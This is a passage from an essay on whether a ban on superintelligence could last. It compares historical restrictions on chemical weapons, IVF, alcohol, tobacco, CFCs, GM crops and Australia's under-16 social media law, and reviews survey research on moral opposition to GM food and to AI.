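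The Protocol appeals to the general opinion of "the civilized world", and Price thinks that phrase shows how the norm worked. Using gas marked a country as uncivilised, but governments worried less about its use on people they already considered uncivilised. In 1919 Winston Churchill favoured using gas against "uncivilised tribes". Italy sprayed it on Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China. In a guest post on the blog Duck of Minerva, Price wrote that governments had long quietly tolerated such use outside the industrialised world. An inborn horror of poison would not by itself explain why people applied the rule so selectively. Cole, writing about the Nazi death camps, says people can override that horror when they regard their victims as less than human.

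### What Americans told pollsters in 1944 and 1945

The first good measurements of public feeling come from the Second World War. According to the National WWII Museum, Gallup asked Americans in March 1945 whether they would approve of using poison gas against the Japanese "if it would shorten the war in the Pacific", and 65% disapproved. Fair's figures, from a collection of wartime polls, differ slightly.

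| Date | Question as Fair describes it | Opposed, from Fair | Opposed, from the National WWII Museum |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Gas on enemy cities, to shorten the war | 76% (German), 71% (Japanese) | 75% |
| March 1945 | Gas on Japanese soldiers | 63% | 65% |
| May 1945 | Gas on Japanese soldiers | 65% | no figure |
| June 1945 | Gas on the Japanese, to save American lives | 49% | 54% |

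Opposition fell to about half by June, after the bloody battle for Okinawa. A change in the question's wording probably explains part of the drop, because only the June version mentioned American lives. Fair puts support that month at 40%.

In the spring polls, the largest group of opponents said they would accept gas if Japan used it first. They objected to starting gas warfare, whereas a strict taboo would have made gas unthinkable even in retaliation. The objection also did not extend to all mass killing, since Gallup (2005) records that 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombings in August 1945.

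### How close the generals came

The historian Barton Bernstein's *Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II* (American Heritage, 1985) reconstructs the American decisions. In December 1943, after more than 3,400 American casualties in four days on the Pacific atoll of Tarawa, the head of the Chemical Warfare Service asked his superiors to let him use gas on the Japanese. The army refused, mainly because Germany might retaliate with gas against the coming landings in France. In 1944 Churchill wanted to drench German cities with gas, and called the moral objection a matter of fashion, like the length of women's skirts. His military advisers talked him out of it, arguing that ordinary bombing was more effective and that Germany would retaliate.

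When Germany surrendered in May 1945, the main military reason for restraint disappeared. The United States had produced about 135,000 tons of chemical agents and Japan 7,500, and Japan had lost control of the air. George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, argued that gas was no less humane than phosphorus or flamethrowers. Douglas MacArthur, who commanded in the Pacific, saw no reason not to use gas at once. Army planners thought that "a program of education" would persuade the public to accept it.

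Marshall apparently never took the plan to President Truman, and the war ended in August. Roosevelt had publicly pledged in 1943 that the United States would not use gas first, and Bernstein thinks the military gain from breaking that pledge would not have justified the loss of prestige. He also thinks Truman might have given in and used gas if the war had lasted into the winter. The norm discouraged the use of gas, but a few more months of heavy casualties might have been enough to override it.

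The earlier treaties also restrained armies indirectly. Price told BackStory that because gas was officially off limits, American officers had struggled to get money for it before the war, and so felt unready to start a gas war. The Germans also felt unready. The Chemical Warfare Service had received about $1.5 million a year in the mid-1930s, compared with $1 billion in 1942. A weak ban that kept funding for gas low for fifteen years may have done more good than the same ban could have done in the middle of a war.

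### Did armies want gas?

Armies' demand for gas mattered most, and Mattox suggests that the great powers gave it up mostly because it was more trouble than it was worth. Wind can blow it back over the troops who released it, masks and protective suits make it less effective, and it is dangerous to store and move. Admiral Ernest King, who led the US Navy, thought that high explosive did more damage pound for pound. The New Republic's *Poison Gas in War*, written during the war, pointed out that mustard gas lingers on the ground and would have slowed the Germans' own advance.

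Gas was much less useful against soldiers who were prepared for it. At Ypres the first cloud opened an 8,000-yard gap in the Allied line, but nine days later the British stopped a German attack that followed a chlorine release. Fair noted that every country that started using gas had chosen an enemy without protection.

But gas still had military value in some places. Alden Waitt, an American general, called it the most promising weapon against Japanese troops in caves, and TIME's *Blood Gas Morality* reported in 1945 that most military thinkers expected it to save Allied lives there. After the war an American expert estimated that German gas could have delayed the invasion of France by six months. The United States and the Soviet Union each built up tens of thousands of tons of chemical weapons during the Cold War, which suggests their armies saw some use for them, if only as a deterrent.

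Price adds that in scores of wars, a country with chemical weapons fought an enemy who could not retaliate in kind and still did not use them. Fear of retaliation cannot explain those cases. Uselessness does not convincingly explain them either, since an enemy without gas is often badly protected against it. Some of these countries may have had easier ways to win, though. Price also argues that armies normally improve a new weapon and find uses for it over time, and that the stigma interrupted this process for gas. If so, the low military value of gas today is partly a result of the taboo. However, both superpowers stockpiled chemical weapons and kept refining them for decades during the Cold War, which counts against this argument.

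Militaries therefore wanted gas, but only to a limited extent. This fits the suggestion, made by Grace among others, that gas was easier to give up than a decisive weapon would have been, but it does not support the stronger claim that nobody wanted it.

### From Iraq to Syria

Iraq used gas against Iran and against its own Kurdish population in the 1980s. Other governments did little, and Cole reports that as many as 25 countries had chemical weapons programmes by the mid-1990s. But Iraq would not admit what it had done, whereas the Germans had openly defended gas as humane. Price takes Iraq's denial as evidence that the norm had grown stronger even as Iraq broke it.

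The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1993, was partly a response to Iraq. It banned possession of chemical weapons, which the Geneva Protocol had not. Price thinks self-interest also played a part. Several Middle Eastern states had kept chemical weapons as a cheap answer to Israel's suspected nuclear arsenal, and the great powers did not want gas to confer the status that nuclear weapons do.

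By the 1990s the chemical industry had switched from opposing a ban to supporting one. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented the large American producers, lobbied the Senate to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention. Chemical weapons made up almost none of its members' business, so a ban would cost them few sales. The convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined, and the association estimated that staying out would put up to $600 million a year in exports at risk. Companies had helped negotiators design inspections that would protect trade secrets, and they did not want the public to associate their products with poison gas. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997. The leading AI companies, by contrast, would have an incentive to oppose a ban on superintelligence.

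In August 2013 a sarin attack in Syria killed about 1,400 people, according to Price. The war had already killed more than 100,000 without outside intervention, but the United States threatened force after the gas attack. Both sides denied responsibility, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and agreed to give up its chemical weapons. Price concluded that the attack had strengthened the taboo, because a norm can survive a violation if others treat it as a violation. His optimism about Syria itself was premature. In 2017 investigators from the United Nations and the convention's inspectorate held the Syrian government responsible for another sarin attack, on the town of Khan Shaykhun.

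### Which came first?

People had disapproved of poison for centuries before the Hague delegates met, so some revulsion came before the ban. But the belief that no decent government could use gas, or even defend using it, came later. In the 1920s senators and veterans argued publicly that gas was humane, and in 1945 about four in ten Americans would have used it to save American lives. By the 1980s, even a government that was using gas would not defend it.

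Price's explanation is that decades without gas kept it unfamiliar. Civilians got used to the bombing of cities, but never to gas. Non-use also became an argument against chemical weapons, whatever had caused it. At a 1990 Senate hearing on Iraq, someone said that chemical weapons must be reprehensible because even Hitler had not used them in battle, though nobody in the room knew why he hadn't.

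Governments were able to ban gas before revulsion at it was widespread, and much of that revulsion developed while the ban was in place. But they were building on an ancient rule against poison, and no rule that old covers AI.

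## Can products that people want be restricted?

Human cloning and poison gas both met strong disapproval and limited demand, so they cannot show which factor mattered more in restricting them. IVF and the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans are more useful cases because disapproval and limited demand did not occur together. Many people disapproved of IVF, but infertile couples wanted it badly. The gases did not disgust people, but governments got rid of them anyway.

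### IVF and alcohol

In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), doctors fertilise an egg in a laboratory and place the embryo in a womb. In 1969, nine years before the first such birth, most Americans polled by Harris said the idea went against God's will. Britain's Medical Research Council refused in 1971 to fund Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, who were developing the technique. Kass, who later defended repugnance at cloning, also criticised IVF early on, arguing that it experimented on the unborn.

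Louise Brown was born healthy in England in July 1978. When Gallup polled Americans the next month, 60% favoured IVF and 28% opposed it, and about half said they would use it themselves if they could not have a child otherwise. Harris and Gallup asked different questions, so nobody can say exactly how far opinion moved, but the first healthy baby seems to have reassured many people. Human cloning has never produced a healthy baby, so we don't know whether one would reduce the persistent disapproval of cloning in Gallup's polls.

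Only a minority needed IVF, but they had poor alternatives. Adoption did not give them a genetically related child, and surgery on blocked fallopian tubes often failed. The United States withheld federal money from IVF research, but private clinics grew without it. Costa Rica's constitutional court banned IVF in 2000. Infertile couples took the case to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which ruled against the ban in 2012, and Costa Rican clinics resumed treatment a few years later. More than ten million people worldwide have been born through IVF and related techniques. In 2024, 82% of Americans told Gallup that IVF was morally acceptable.

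American campaigners against alcohol were much more successful at first. Churches and temperance groups spent decades presenting the saloon as a moral evil that ruined families, and more than half the states had their own bans before the national one began in January 1920. Forty-six of the 48 states eventually ratified the constitutional amendment that established the national ban. Prohibition outlawed making, transporting and selling alcohol, but not drinking it.

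No reliable polls exist from the Prohibition era. When the magazine *Literary Digest* sent out ballots in 1922, about 39% of those who replied wanted strict enforcement, 41% wanted to allow light wine and beer, and 21% wanted repeal. By 1932 almost three-quarters wanted repeal. The magazine later predicted the wrong winner of the 1936 presidential election, so its figures are only a rough guide.

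Prohibition reduced drinking. Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991, from records such as cirrhosis deaths, that alcohol consumption first fell to about 30% of its earlier level, then recovered to 60–70% within several years. Soft drinks were a poor substitute for alcohol, and almost anyone could ferment fruit or sugar at home. Smuggling and gang violence discredited the law. The Depression then made legal brewing attractive as a source of jobs and taxes, since alcohol had supplied about 30% of federal revenue before the income tax. The states ratified repeal in December 1933.

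Popular demand therefore only partly explains the end of Prohibition, which might have lasted longer without the Depression. But a moral movement strong enough to amend the constitution could not keep a mass product banned for even fourteen years.

### Cigarettes

Cigarettes also had moral opponents early on. About fifteen American states banned selling them between the 1890s and the early 1920s, but all had repealed their bans by 1927. Smoking then became a mass habit. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General's report on smoking and disease, 42% of American adults smoked, and most people saw nothing shameful in it. The share of Americans who told Gallup that smoking caused cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968.

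Governments left cigarettes on sale but gradually made smoking less convenient. The United States banned cigarette advertising on radio and television in 1971 and had banned smoking on most domestic flights by 1990. Ireland banned smoking in workplaces, including pubs, in 2004. Many governments also raised taxes and put warnings on packets. Smokers had no good substitute until nicotine gum arrived in the 1980s and e-cigarettes much later. By the mid-2020s, only about one American adult in ten smoked.

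Disgust at smoking seems to have grown over time. In 1999 the psychologists Paul Rozin and Leher Singh described this change as moralization, in which people come to judge a preference or a practical question as a matter of right and wrong. Evidence that second-hand smoke harms others probably helped, because people could no longer see smoking as a risk only to the smoker.

Outright bans on tobacco have done worse. Bhutan banned its sale in 2004 and began allowing it again in 2020. New Zealand passed a law in 2022 that would have stopped anyone born after 2008 from ever buying cigarettes legally, but a new government repealed it in 2024 before that part took effect. Most Americans didn't smoke in 2018, but only about a quarter told Gallup they would make smoking illegal. So the public can stigmatize a popular product and restrict it heavily without wanting to ban it.

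### CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are the best precedent for advocates of a ban. They were widely used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans because they do not burn and are barely toxic. By the late 1980s the world was making about a million tonnes a year. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. People worried about skin cancer but felt no revulsion at the products that used CFCs.

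Spray cans were easy to change because manufacturers could use other gases or a simple pump. American shoppers began avoiding CFC sprays, and the United States banned most of them in 1978. Refrigeration was harder, and chemical companies had largely stopped looking for substitutes by the early 1980s, when further regulation seemed unlikely. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. The next year DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, endorsed international limits.

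The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed its members to halve CFC production by the end of the century. They later agreed to end it almost completely, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones, which received money to help them switch. The protocol also limits trade in CFCs with non-members, which gave countries a reason to join, and every country now has. In 2018, scientists detected new emissions of one CFC. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there acted.

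The world gave up CFCs in spray cans because substitutes existed, but for many other uses governments agreed to cuts before replacements were on sale. The prospect of those cuts gave companies a reason to develop replacements. Still, negotiators had good grounds to think that chemists could find them within several years, and nobody was asking households to give up refrigeration.

### Modified crops in Europe

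Genetically modified crops met more moral opposition in the European Union than CFCs did, and benefited shoppers less. The main early varieties were soya that survived weedkiller and maize that resisted insects. These helped farmers and seed companies, but the food tasted the same and was rarely noticeably cheaper, and ordinary crops were an easy substitute.

Public opposition to genetically modified food developed over time. In 1996 British supermarkets began selling a purée made from genetically modified tomatoes. It was clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary purée, and shoppers bought well over a million cans. The supermarkets withdrew it in 1999, after unlabelled modified soya had arrived from America and mad cow disease had damaged trust in food regulators. In the EU's 2010 Eurobarometer survey, 61% of Europeans opposed encouraging modified food and 70% called it fundamentally unnatural.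 Psychologists have studied whether people would still oppose the food if it were proven safe.

The EU approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004. The World Trade Organization ruled against that delay in 2006, but approvals for growing remained very rare. Since 2015, member states have been able to forbid cultivation, and more than half have done so in all or part of their territory. EU farmers grow one type of modified maize, mostly in Spain.

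The EU imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soya a year, largely for animal feed, and most of it is genetically modified. Shops don't have to label meat and milk from animals fed on it. Europeans have kept modified crops out of their fields and mostly off their ingredient lists, but they rely on them for animal feed, where replacing them would be expensive and few shoppers notice.

### Australia's minimum age for social media

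On 10 December 2025 Australia became the first country to bar children under 16 from holding social media accounts. Companies must take reasonable steps to find and remove underage accounts, and the law does not punish children or parents. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, listed ten platforms it thought the law covered, including Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube.

Australia banned children from social media even though they used it widely. *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026) cites a study for the Australian government, which found that 96% of children aged 10 to 15 used social media and that about 70% of those users had seen harmful content. Most adults, who keep their own accounts, supported the law. Monash University's *4 in 5 Australian adults support social media ban for kids* reported 79% support among 1,598 adults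 as the law took effect, ranging from 72% of those aged 18 to 24 to 87% of those over 64. Dudley-Nicholson's *More young people like social media ban than oppose it* described a survey of more than 1,000 young people in which supporters outnumbered opponents, but more than half of those the law affected opposed it.

Companies removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first three months, according to the regulator's count reported by Social Media Today. Meta put its total for Facebook and Instagram at 1,536,000 over the first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). These totals don't measure how many children stopped using the platforms. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many must have had several accounts, and a child who loses one can open another.

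Surveys of children are more informative. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compared the answers 803 children aged 10 to 15 gave shortly before the law began with those they gave in March and April 2026. It also included answers from a parent of each child.

| Measure | Before | After about three months |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
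| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who thought most children their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who thought those without it were missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Parents at least somewhat supportive of the law | 68.6% | 68.1% |

Account ownership fell by about ten percentage points, but use fell by only four. Children can use some platforms without logging in, or borrow someone else's account. Among those who still had their own, half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said it had got their age wrong. About 37% had given a false age. Few needed technical tricks, because the companies' checks were so weak.

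The share of children who thought most of their peers used social media fell by eleven points, more than twice the fall in actual use. If children join mainly because their friends are there, this change in belief could reduce use later, but it could also fade once they notice that their friends still use social media. Parents may also be noticing less, since the share who did not know that their child had used social media in the past four weeks rose from 23% to 33%.

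The eSafety Commissioner is evaluating a law that it also enforces, although Stanford University researchers helped to design the study and reviewed the report. An independent study of 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17, published in the *British Medical Journal*, had less encouraging results. About 86% of those under 16 were still using a restricted platform three months after the law began, according to the University of Newcastle's *Australia's social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026). About a third had encountered no age check.

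One Newcastle result is a little more encouraging. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15, while it rose from 80% to 89% among older teenagers the law did not cover. The older group is a rough guide to what might have happened without the law. But the groups were small, and the researchers found no substantive overall change in daily use or time spent.

ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) cites government research in which seven in ten underage children kept accounts on four major platforms. This is higher than the 42% in the regulator's survey, probably because it covers only children who had accounts to begin with.

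Most parents have so far continued to support the law despite its weak results. Biometric Update's *FOSI reports suggest support growing for Australia's social media age minimum* describes a separate survey in which parental support was 65% before the law and 66% after, and children's support had grown. YouGov found that 95% of Australians wanted further action or refinement, which could mean stricter rules or milder ones. Government ministers chose stricter rules, announcing a plan in June 2026 to double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let the regulator demand evidence from companies, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). The law also faces two challenges, which Australia's High Court heard in November.

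iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reported that the government has compared the law to a minimum drinking age. Teenagers break drinking laws everywhere, yet few adults want to repeal them. A restriction can therefore survive politically while achieving much less than lawmakers hoped, as the Australian law has so far. Companies had barely begun proper age checks when the early studies took place, so the regulator planned further surveys at six, twelve and twenty-four months.

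### Nine cases compared

The table combines these six cases with human cloning, animal cloning and chemical weapons. Its entries are judgements, especially for the years before polling.

| Case | Early public opinion | Demand | Substitutes | What governments restricted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Overwhelming disapproval | Very few would-be buyers | IVF, donor eggs and sperm | Cloned births, in many countries | No reliably reported birth |
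| Animal cloning | Majority disapproval | Small paying market | Ordinary breeding | Little in the US, more in Europe | Legal, growing trade |
| Chemical weapons | Old horror of poison, but many defenders | Moderate, from armies | High explosive | Use, later possession | Rare use, with grave violations |
| IVF | Widespread disapproval before the first birth | Intense, from a minority | Poor | Mostly public funding; all IVF in Costa Rica | Wide acceptance; Costa Rica's ban fell |
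| Alcohol in the US | Strong moral campaign, divided public | Mass | Poor | Making and selling | Repeal within 14 years |
| Tobacco | Wide acceptance by mid-century | Mass and addictive | Poor for decades | Advertising, places, sales to minors | Large, slow fall in smoking |
| CFCs | Worry without disgust | Large, through everyday goods | Good for sprays, later for cooling | Production and trade | Almost complete phase-out |
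| Modified crops in the EU | Mixed, then majority opposition | Weak from shoppers, stronger from farmers | Ordinary crops | Growing and labelling | Little grown, much imported as feed |
| Social media under 16 in Australia | Strong adult support for limits | Nearly universal among children | Messaging, games, other apps | Accounts | Law in force, most children still online |

CFCs were in strong demand and did not provoke moral revulsion, yet the ban on them has held for decades. This contradicts the claim that a ban needs both revulsion and weak demand, and seems to contradict the more cautious claim that it needs at least one of them. A sceptic can reply that people wanted cold food and hairspray and did not care which gas was inside, so demand for CFCs themselves was weak as soon as something else did the job.

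That is a reasonable reply, but it implies that the number of people who use AI would matter less than whether permitted AI could give them most of what they want. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence think it could. Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize think no substitute would provide the same economic and military advantage. The example of CFCs cannot settle that disagreement, because no government expected better refrigerants to help it dominate its rivals.

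The claim that revulsion and weak demand are enough for a ban fits human cloning and, less well, genetically modified crops in Europe, but not nuclear weapons.

The modest claim that revulsion and weak demand make a ban easier still holds. Prohibition and Costa Rica's ban on IVF took away something that people badly wanted and could not easily replace, and neither ban lasted. Limits on cigarettes lasted, but they left adults free to buy them. A ban on every chatbot would look more like Prohibition, while a ban on superintelligence alone would take away nothing that consumers now have. That narrower ban might be closer to the one on CFCs, provided that governments could separate superintelligence from chatbots.

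Restrictions are also easier to enforce when fewer parties have to obey them. The Montreal Protocol mainly bound a fairly small number of chemical producers, while Prohibition had to stop anyone with sugar and yeast from making alcohol. The concentrated supply of AI chips would therefore make a ban on AI easier to enforce, but that doesn't guarantee it would work. Australia's social media age limit also binds only a handful of companies, and most of the children it covers still use social media.

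### Longer lists of restraint

Grace lists valuable technologies whose research or use has been much slower than it could have been because of worries about safety or ethics. Her list includes nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering, new recreational drugs and gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. She also includes a vaccine against strep A bacteria. American regulators barred human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

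Most of Grace's examples are delays, and some of the technologies are widely used. The examples are good evidence against the idea that a valuable technology always advances as fast as it can, but weaker evidence that a society can forgo one permanently. She adds that progress can be slow even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

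Matthijs Maas, who studies law and AI governance, has collected a longer list of abandoned or delayed technologies, with more military examples. The United States gave up nuclear-powered aircraft and a cruise missile with a nuclear engine. Edward Teller's design for a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, most ended without a bomb. The Soviet Union cancelled an early national computer network. In England, investors avoided mechanised sawmills for a very long time because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

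Maas finds many motives in these cases, including cost, danger, treaties and quarrels between departments. Public aversion is only one of them, which counts against the idea that restraint always depends on disgust. But almost none of the military projects had ordinary customers, so his list provides little evidence about popular products. Maas thinks restraint was easier when a project took many years and earned nothing along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He considers these conditions weaker or absent for AI.

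### Why the cases give no odds

The table and the longer lists can't be used to estimate how likely a ban on AI is to last. That would require a base rate, the share of all attempts at restraint that succeeded, but people usually choose cases because they are famous or illustrate a point. The nine in the table were chosen partly because, in several of them, the level of disapproval did not correspond to the level of demand.

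Cases chosen this way can refute a universal claim, but they are useless for estimating odds. It is too early to judge Australia. Restraint has broadly held in five of the other eight cases, or 63%: human cloning, chemical weapons, tobacco, CFCs and European crops. Adding twenty forgotten bans that failed would lower the rate to 5 in 28, or 18%, while adding twenty technologies that people quietly gave up would raise it to 25 in 28, or 89%.

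People overlook some failed bans and some cases of successful restraint. Charles II of England ordered coffee houses to close in December 1675 but withdrew the order within two weeks. Few people now cite this ban in arguments about technology. Maas argues that people also underestimate restraint because unbuilt machines leave little trace. Anyone who finds plans for one may assume that it would never have worked, even if its designers dropped it because it was dangerous.

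Cases of technological restraint are hard to count even with good records. Someone would have to decide whether a ten-gigaton bomb is a separate technology or just a larger bomb, and whether abandoning a project that was both risky and too expensive counts as restraint. Researchers might get a fairer sample by taking every product that legislatures tried to ban in some past decade and tracking what happened to each. This would include failed bans but miss inventions that people abandoned before any legislature heard of them.

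## Do people feel moral revulsion towards AI?

Many people could think AI morally wrong even if sceptics of an AI ban are right that few find it disgusting. Someone might refuse to use an AI image generator because the pictures make them queasy, because they fear where the technology is heading, because the pictures are poor, or because they think using it is wrong. Better pictures might win over someone who objects to the quality, but probably not someone who objects on principle.

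Surveys often confuse disgust with fear, because people call almost anything they dislike "disgusting". Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, avoided this by asking about specific reactions. Students rated how much events such as stepping on dog poop or standing close to someone with body odour made them gag, feel nauseated or lose their appetite, which is disgust in the strict sense. They also rated how much each event made them feel creeped out or want to run away, which are signs of fear, or want to reprimand someone, which is a sign of disapproval.

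Three weeks later, the same students said whether they would restrict modified food, nuclear power and stem cell research, no matter how great the benefits or small the risks. Among the 130 who finished the study, those who were easily creeped out were more likely to say yes. A tendency to gag didn't separately predict their answers. These 130 students can't show how the public feels, but some of the people who picked "disgust" in May's cloning study may have meant that cloning gave them the creeps.

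To separate practical objections from moral conviction, psychologists ask whether any facts would change a person's mind.

### A test from modified food

For *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (2016), Scott, Inbar and Rozin asked 859 Americans in 2013 whether genetically engineering plants and animals should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". They classed opponents who agreed as consequence-insensitive. To test for other signs of moral conviction, they also asked whether a small amount would be as wrong as a large amount, and whether the practice would be wrong even in a country where everyone accepted it. Four in five respondents gave the same answer to all three questions.

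The researchers dropped 56 people who contradicted themselves. Of the rest, 64% opposed genetic modification, and 71% of those opponents would prohibit it whatever the consequences. Inbar, Scott and Rozin presented a later survey, which included Germany and France, as *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* (2019) and published the full results as *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (2025).

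| Survey | Did not oppose | Opposed, but might change their mind | Opposed whatever the consequences | Consequence-insensitive share of opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2013 | 36% | 19% | 46% | 71% |
| United States, later survey | 35% | 12% | 53% | 81% |
| Germany | 17% | 10% | 73% | 87% |
| France | 9% | 6% | 85% | 93% |

In the 2013 survey, people who opposed genetically modified food more strongly also felt more disgust. Respondents imagined someone eating modified tomatoes, apples, tuna or milk and rated their own disgust from 1 to 9. Those who opposed it whatever the consequences averaged 5.5, other opponents 4.4 and supporters 2.6. But moral conviction doesn't require disgust. When Scott and colleagues asked about fishing that kills dolphins, 72% would prohibit it whatever the consequences, and their answers were more closely related to anger than to disgust.

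Moral conviction also does not reliably change what people buy. Almost half of the 2013 sample would have banned genetically modified food however beneficial it was, yet many packaged foods in American shops contained modified maize or soya. Scott and colleagues thought many opponents were probably eating these foods regularly, perhaps without knowing.

### Do people mean what they tick?

Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that the opponents did care about harm. Among those classed as consequence-insensitive, the belief that modified food was risky predicted support for restrictions much better than disgust did, with standardised coefficients of 0.56 and 0.08. Each coefficient is the change in support, in standard deviations, when that predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

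Gray and Schein wrote that harm explained over thirty times as much of the variation as disgust. That figure seems to come from squaring the coefficients, which differ sevenfold, a smaller but still large gap. Squaring them shows how much of the variation each factor explains only if perceived risk and disgust are unrelated, and people who find a food disgusting also tend to think it dangerous.

Gray and Schein also doubted that people can answer the question as it was meant. Someone who believes that modified food causes cancer may be unable to imagine it with great benefits and hardly any risks, and would tick "prohibit" while thinking only about cancer. They asked readers to apply the same question to child prostitution. Nearly everyone would prohibit it no matter how great the benefits, because it harms children.

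*Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?* tested this doubt in five further studies. Many apparent absolutists had misunderstood the key question or could not give a valid answer. When the researchers clarified the question and excluded people who could not answer it, the share of absolutists fell to nearly zero. When they helped opponents imagine a world where modified food was safe and useful, most were willing to welcome it in that world.

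Some evidence points the other way. In a pilot study, Scott and colleagues had some people read ten arguments for modified food, including that it could prevent blindness among the poor, before taking the test. Of those people, 29% were absolutely opposed, compared with 35% of those who took the test first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Inbar and colleagues found that consequence-insensitive opponents were less willing than other opponents to eat modified food and more willing to campaign against it. So the test does identify people who care a good deal about the issue, though it probably overstates how many of them would never change their minds.

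### The same test applied to AI

Yoel Inbar, who helped devise the food survey, also worked on the main study of moral opposition to AI, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* (Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026). It examines why people resist AI even when it would help them.

Researchers first analysed the moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. AI attracted slightly more of it than genetically modified food and vaccines. Moral language about AI rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to a summary reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence*. The headlines are evidence of how the media framed AI, but only indirect evidence of what readers felt. Journalists can also use moral language to praise a technology or to report a dispute about it.

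The next three studies surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. A minority of respondents opposed each use, ranging from 6% for the least opposed to 44% for the most opposed.

Most of those who did object passed all three parts of the food test. They said that they would still object if the benefits were large and the risks small, that the amount made no difference, and that the practice would be wrong everywhere. If this was true of the most opposed use, between 22% and 44% of all respondents objected to it on principle. In the later American survey, 53% objected to modified food on principle.

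An early version of the study had a more mixed result. Most opponents of AI art, AI companions and legal AI disregarded risks and benefits, but most opponents of chatbots, the form of AI that people know best, did not.

The researchers then used structural equation modelling, a statistical method for finding hidden factors behind people's answers, and found that a single factor fitted best. A person who moralized AI art also tended to moralize legal AI and AI companions, even though these have little in common in practice. Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist at the University of Toronto and one of the researchers, thinks this suggests that much of the opposition is a conviction that using AI is wrong, "full stop", in the words of Heterodox Academy's *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026).

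Other explanations would fit a single factor too. Someone who believes that all AI is dangerous, or who distrusts the few companies that sell most of it, would also object to many uses. Even with a single factor, people could object much more to some uses than to others, just as some exams are much harder than others even though pupils who do well in one subject tend to do well in the rest.

When asked why, the people who moralized AI mostly gave practical reasons. According to the summary on Marginal Revolution, these are rationalizations, and if someone offers three reasons and each fails under mild scrutiny, "You're watching someone feel." That may be right, but a person with three honest practical worries would also list them one after another. Gray and Schein's criticism also applies here, because people who think AI is harmful may find it hard to imagine a harmless version.

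The last study is the most informative because it measured behaviour. The researchers invited back people from the earlier surveys, 75 or 573 days later, for a grading task in which using AI would have benefited them. People whose earlier moralization score was one standard deviation higher used the AI 42% less. If scores follow a bell curve, a person one standard deviation above the average moralizes AI more than about 84% of people.

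That is a large difference, and people gave something up to act on their view. Their attitude also came before the task, so the task cannot have caused it. But the result does not prove a moral motive, because people who thought AI was unreliable might have scored high on moralization and also avoided AI because of its unreliability.

Inzlicht stresses that people who moralize AI are a minority, "despite how loud they are". He wrote this when introducing an essay by Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, which asks whether their position is reasonable.

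The food test measures conviction, which can come with anger, as the answers about dolphins showed. There is much less evidence about disgust at AI itself. Kodapanakkal and colleagues (2022) gave Americans moral or practical arguments against hiring algorithms and crime-surveillance technology. Both kinds persuaded people, but only the moral arguments made them see their opposition as more of a moral matter. Exploratory analyses suggested that anger and disgust may have driven this change. The study used "disgust" in its everyday sense, so it does not answer Royzman's complaint.

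### One hundred uses of AI

The surveys of art, chatbots and companions covered only a few uses of AI. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans about a hundred uses, half personal and half organisational, including having a romantic relationship with a robot and letting AI decide criminal sentences. Each person rated twelve uses from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), so the average for each use is based on about 70 ratings.

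Average ratings of the uses ranged from highly unacceptable to fully acceptable. Thanking an AI assistant was rated the most acceptable. People also accepted shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to go on existing. Differences between the uses explained 37% of the variation in individual ratings, and the rest came from differences between people and from chance.

Respondents also marked whether each use was risky, dishonest or unnatural, whether it benefited someone, and whether it reduced accountability. Together, these five qualities predicted a use's average acceptability very accurately. People might have called a use unnatural simply because they already disliked it, so Eriksson and colleagues averaged the views of those who accepted a use and those who rejected it, with equal weight for each side. The qualities still predicted acceptability.

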